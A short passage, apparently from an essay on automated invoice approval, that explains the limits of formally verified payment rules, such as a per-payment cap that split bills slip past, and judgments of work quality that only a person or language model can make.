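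The specification can still be wrong. The company set the 5,000 limit so that a person would see every large purchase, but the rule applies to each payment rather than the whole order. A supplier with an order for 20,000 can therefore send four bills of 5,000, and the program will approve them all. Once someone notices, they can fix the rule in one line, and a solver can then prove that no order above the limit gets paid without a person's approval.

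The rest of the pipeline can still work badly when the payments are guarded. If the reader overlooks a bill, the company pays late. If it misreads an account number, the approver refers a valid bill to a staff member, so a reader that often makes this mistake creates a lot of work.

The objection is hardest to answer when a payment depends on whether the supplier did the job. For a delivery of shelves, a warehouse worker can scan each box, and the approver can require a matching scan. For a lawyer's advice or a repaired roof, someone has to judge whether the work was good enough. The company can add "work accepted" to the approver's conditions, but the proof then covers only what happens after a person or a language model has marked the work as accepted.
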